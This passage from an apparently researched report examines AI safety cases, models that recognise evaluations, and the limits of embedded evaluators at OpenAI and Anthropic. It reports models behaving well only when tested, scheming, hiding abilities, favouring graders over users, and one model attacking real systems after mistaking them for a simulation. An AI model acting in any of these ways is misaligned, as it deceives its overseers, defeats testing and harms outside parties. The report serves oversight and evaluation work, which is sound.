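Feakins and co-authors offer their own example of a safety argument, which covers weapons and deceptive models and has separate branches for development, release and later use. It illustrates the structure but isn't a finished case for a real system. They also concede that many numerical methods from older industries may not work for AI, and that AI has few detailed standards like those that specify what an aircraft or car manufacturer must show. Following their advice would give readers a better record of what the developer considered,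 but someone would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it expects to be checked. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, lists this problem in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) among the main limits of testing a finished model shortly before release. It adds that a model may do harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that many risks depend as much on that company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

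An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken the evidence from a pass. A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model would sabotage important work. Its tests would catch 90% of such models if they couldn't recognise a test, so a pass would reduce the chance to about 0.5%. If such a model instead recognised the tests 90% of the time and behaved well whenever it did, it would pass 91% of the time. The developer would see the same result, but the chance of sabotage would fall only to about 4.6%.

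A model's ability to recognise tests could also make a safety technique look more effective than it is. Feakins cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the training had also made the model better at spotting tests, some of that improvement might disappear in real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work by the two organisations showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The organisations also found that, as training continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users ask for.

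Models can make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During the intrusions described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation and attacked real systems. Making tests more realistic so that models don't recognize them may make this confusion more likely, because it gives a model more reason to suspect that any real situation is a test. This is an inference from one incident, and nobody has shown that realistic tests cause the confusion.

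A model's ability to recognize tests mainly weakens evidence that the model did *not* do something, such as hide its abilities or undermine its developer. When a red-teamer gets a correct answer to a forbidden question, it hardly matters whether the model suspected a test, because the answer would be just as useful to an attacker. Monitoring real use avoids artificial tests but can still miss a model that hides what it is doing.

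Apollo's answer is to check several claims that would be hard to fake together. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it argues that a developer must be able to show that:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted to do so while the company was using it internally.
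4. People would detect any reasoning about doing so.

Recognition mainly threatens the second claim. A reviewer could check the first against training records, regardless of how the model behaves in tests. The fourth depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. Feakins names less readable reasoning as a hazard that managers should consider before adopting a new design. Checking most of these claims requires records that only the developer has.

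### Developers as their own judges

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret its evidence favourably. Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety case will argue for safety. They want challengers to argue the other side, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found the risk partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

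Unlike a defendant in court, an AI developer usually chooses who challenges its case, decides which documents the challenger may read, and makes the final judgment.

Even outsiders may depend on the technology they are judging. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a third researcher, Greenblatt, spent six days in total on site investigating OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time on site might have let people check more of the material themselves.

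### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitments as giving evaluators access like an employee's to training, testing and deployment. Apollo welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

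On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. The delay protects the public from attackers who might exploit an unfixed flaw, but it also means that a published assessment can stay uncorrected for a while after the company and the assessor know it is wrong.

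A week later, major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House whose terms included independent external auditors. Anthropic then named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not settled, and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

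By mid-October, Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security executives mostly welcomed the decision, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wanted the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. METR's November review, which found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, suggests that a small team can reach an important conclusion if it focuses on one question.

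OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak with |
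| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of its monitoring is planned | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

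Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

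The restrictions on conversations may matter most. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. According to Head Topics' version of the report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on the approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

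An employee with doubts might hesitate to speak even with permission. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage conversations that reveal unlisted hazards.

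The agreements do let assessors disclose some limits on their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body.

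The two pilots with fixed lengths last six weeks and four months, so their findings will start to go out of date when the assessors leave. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. For now, Transluce must give its complete findings to the board committee but can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't tell the public if it found that an assessment of one of those models was out of date.
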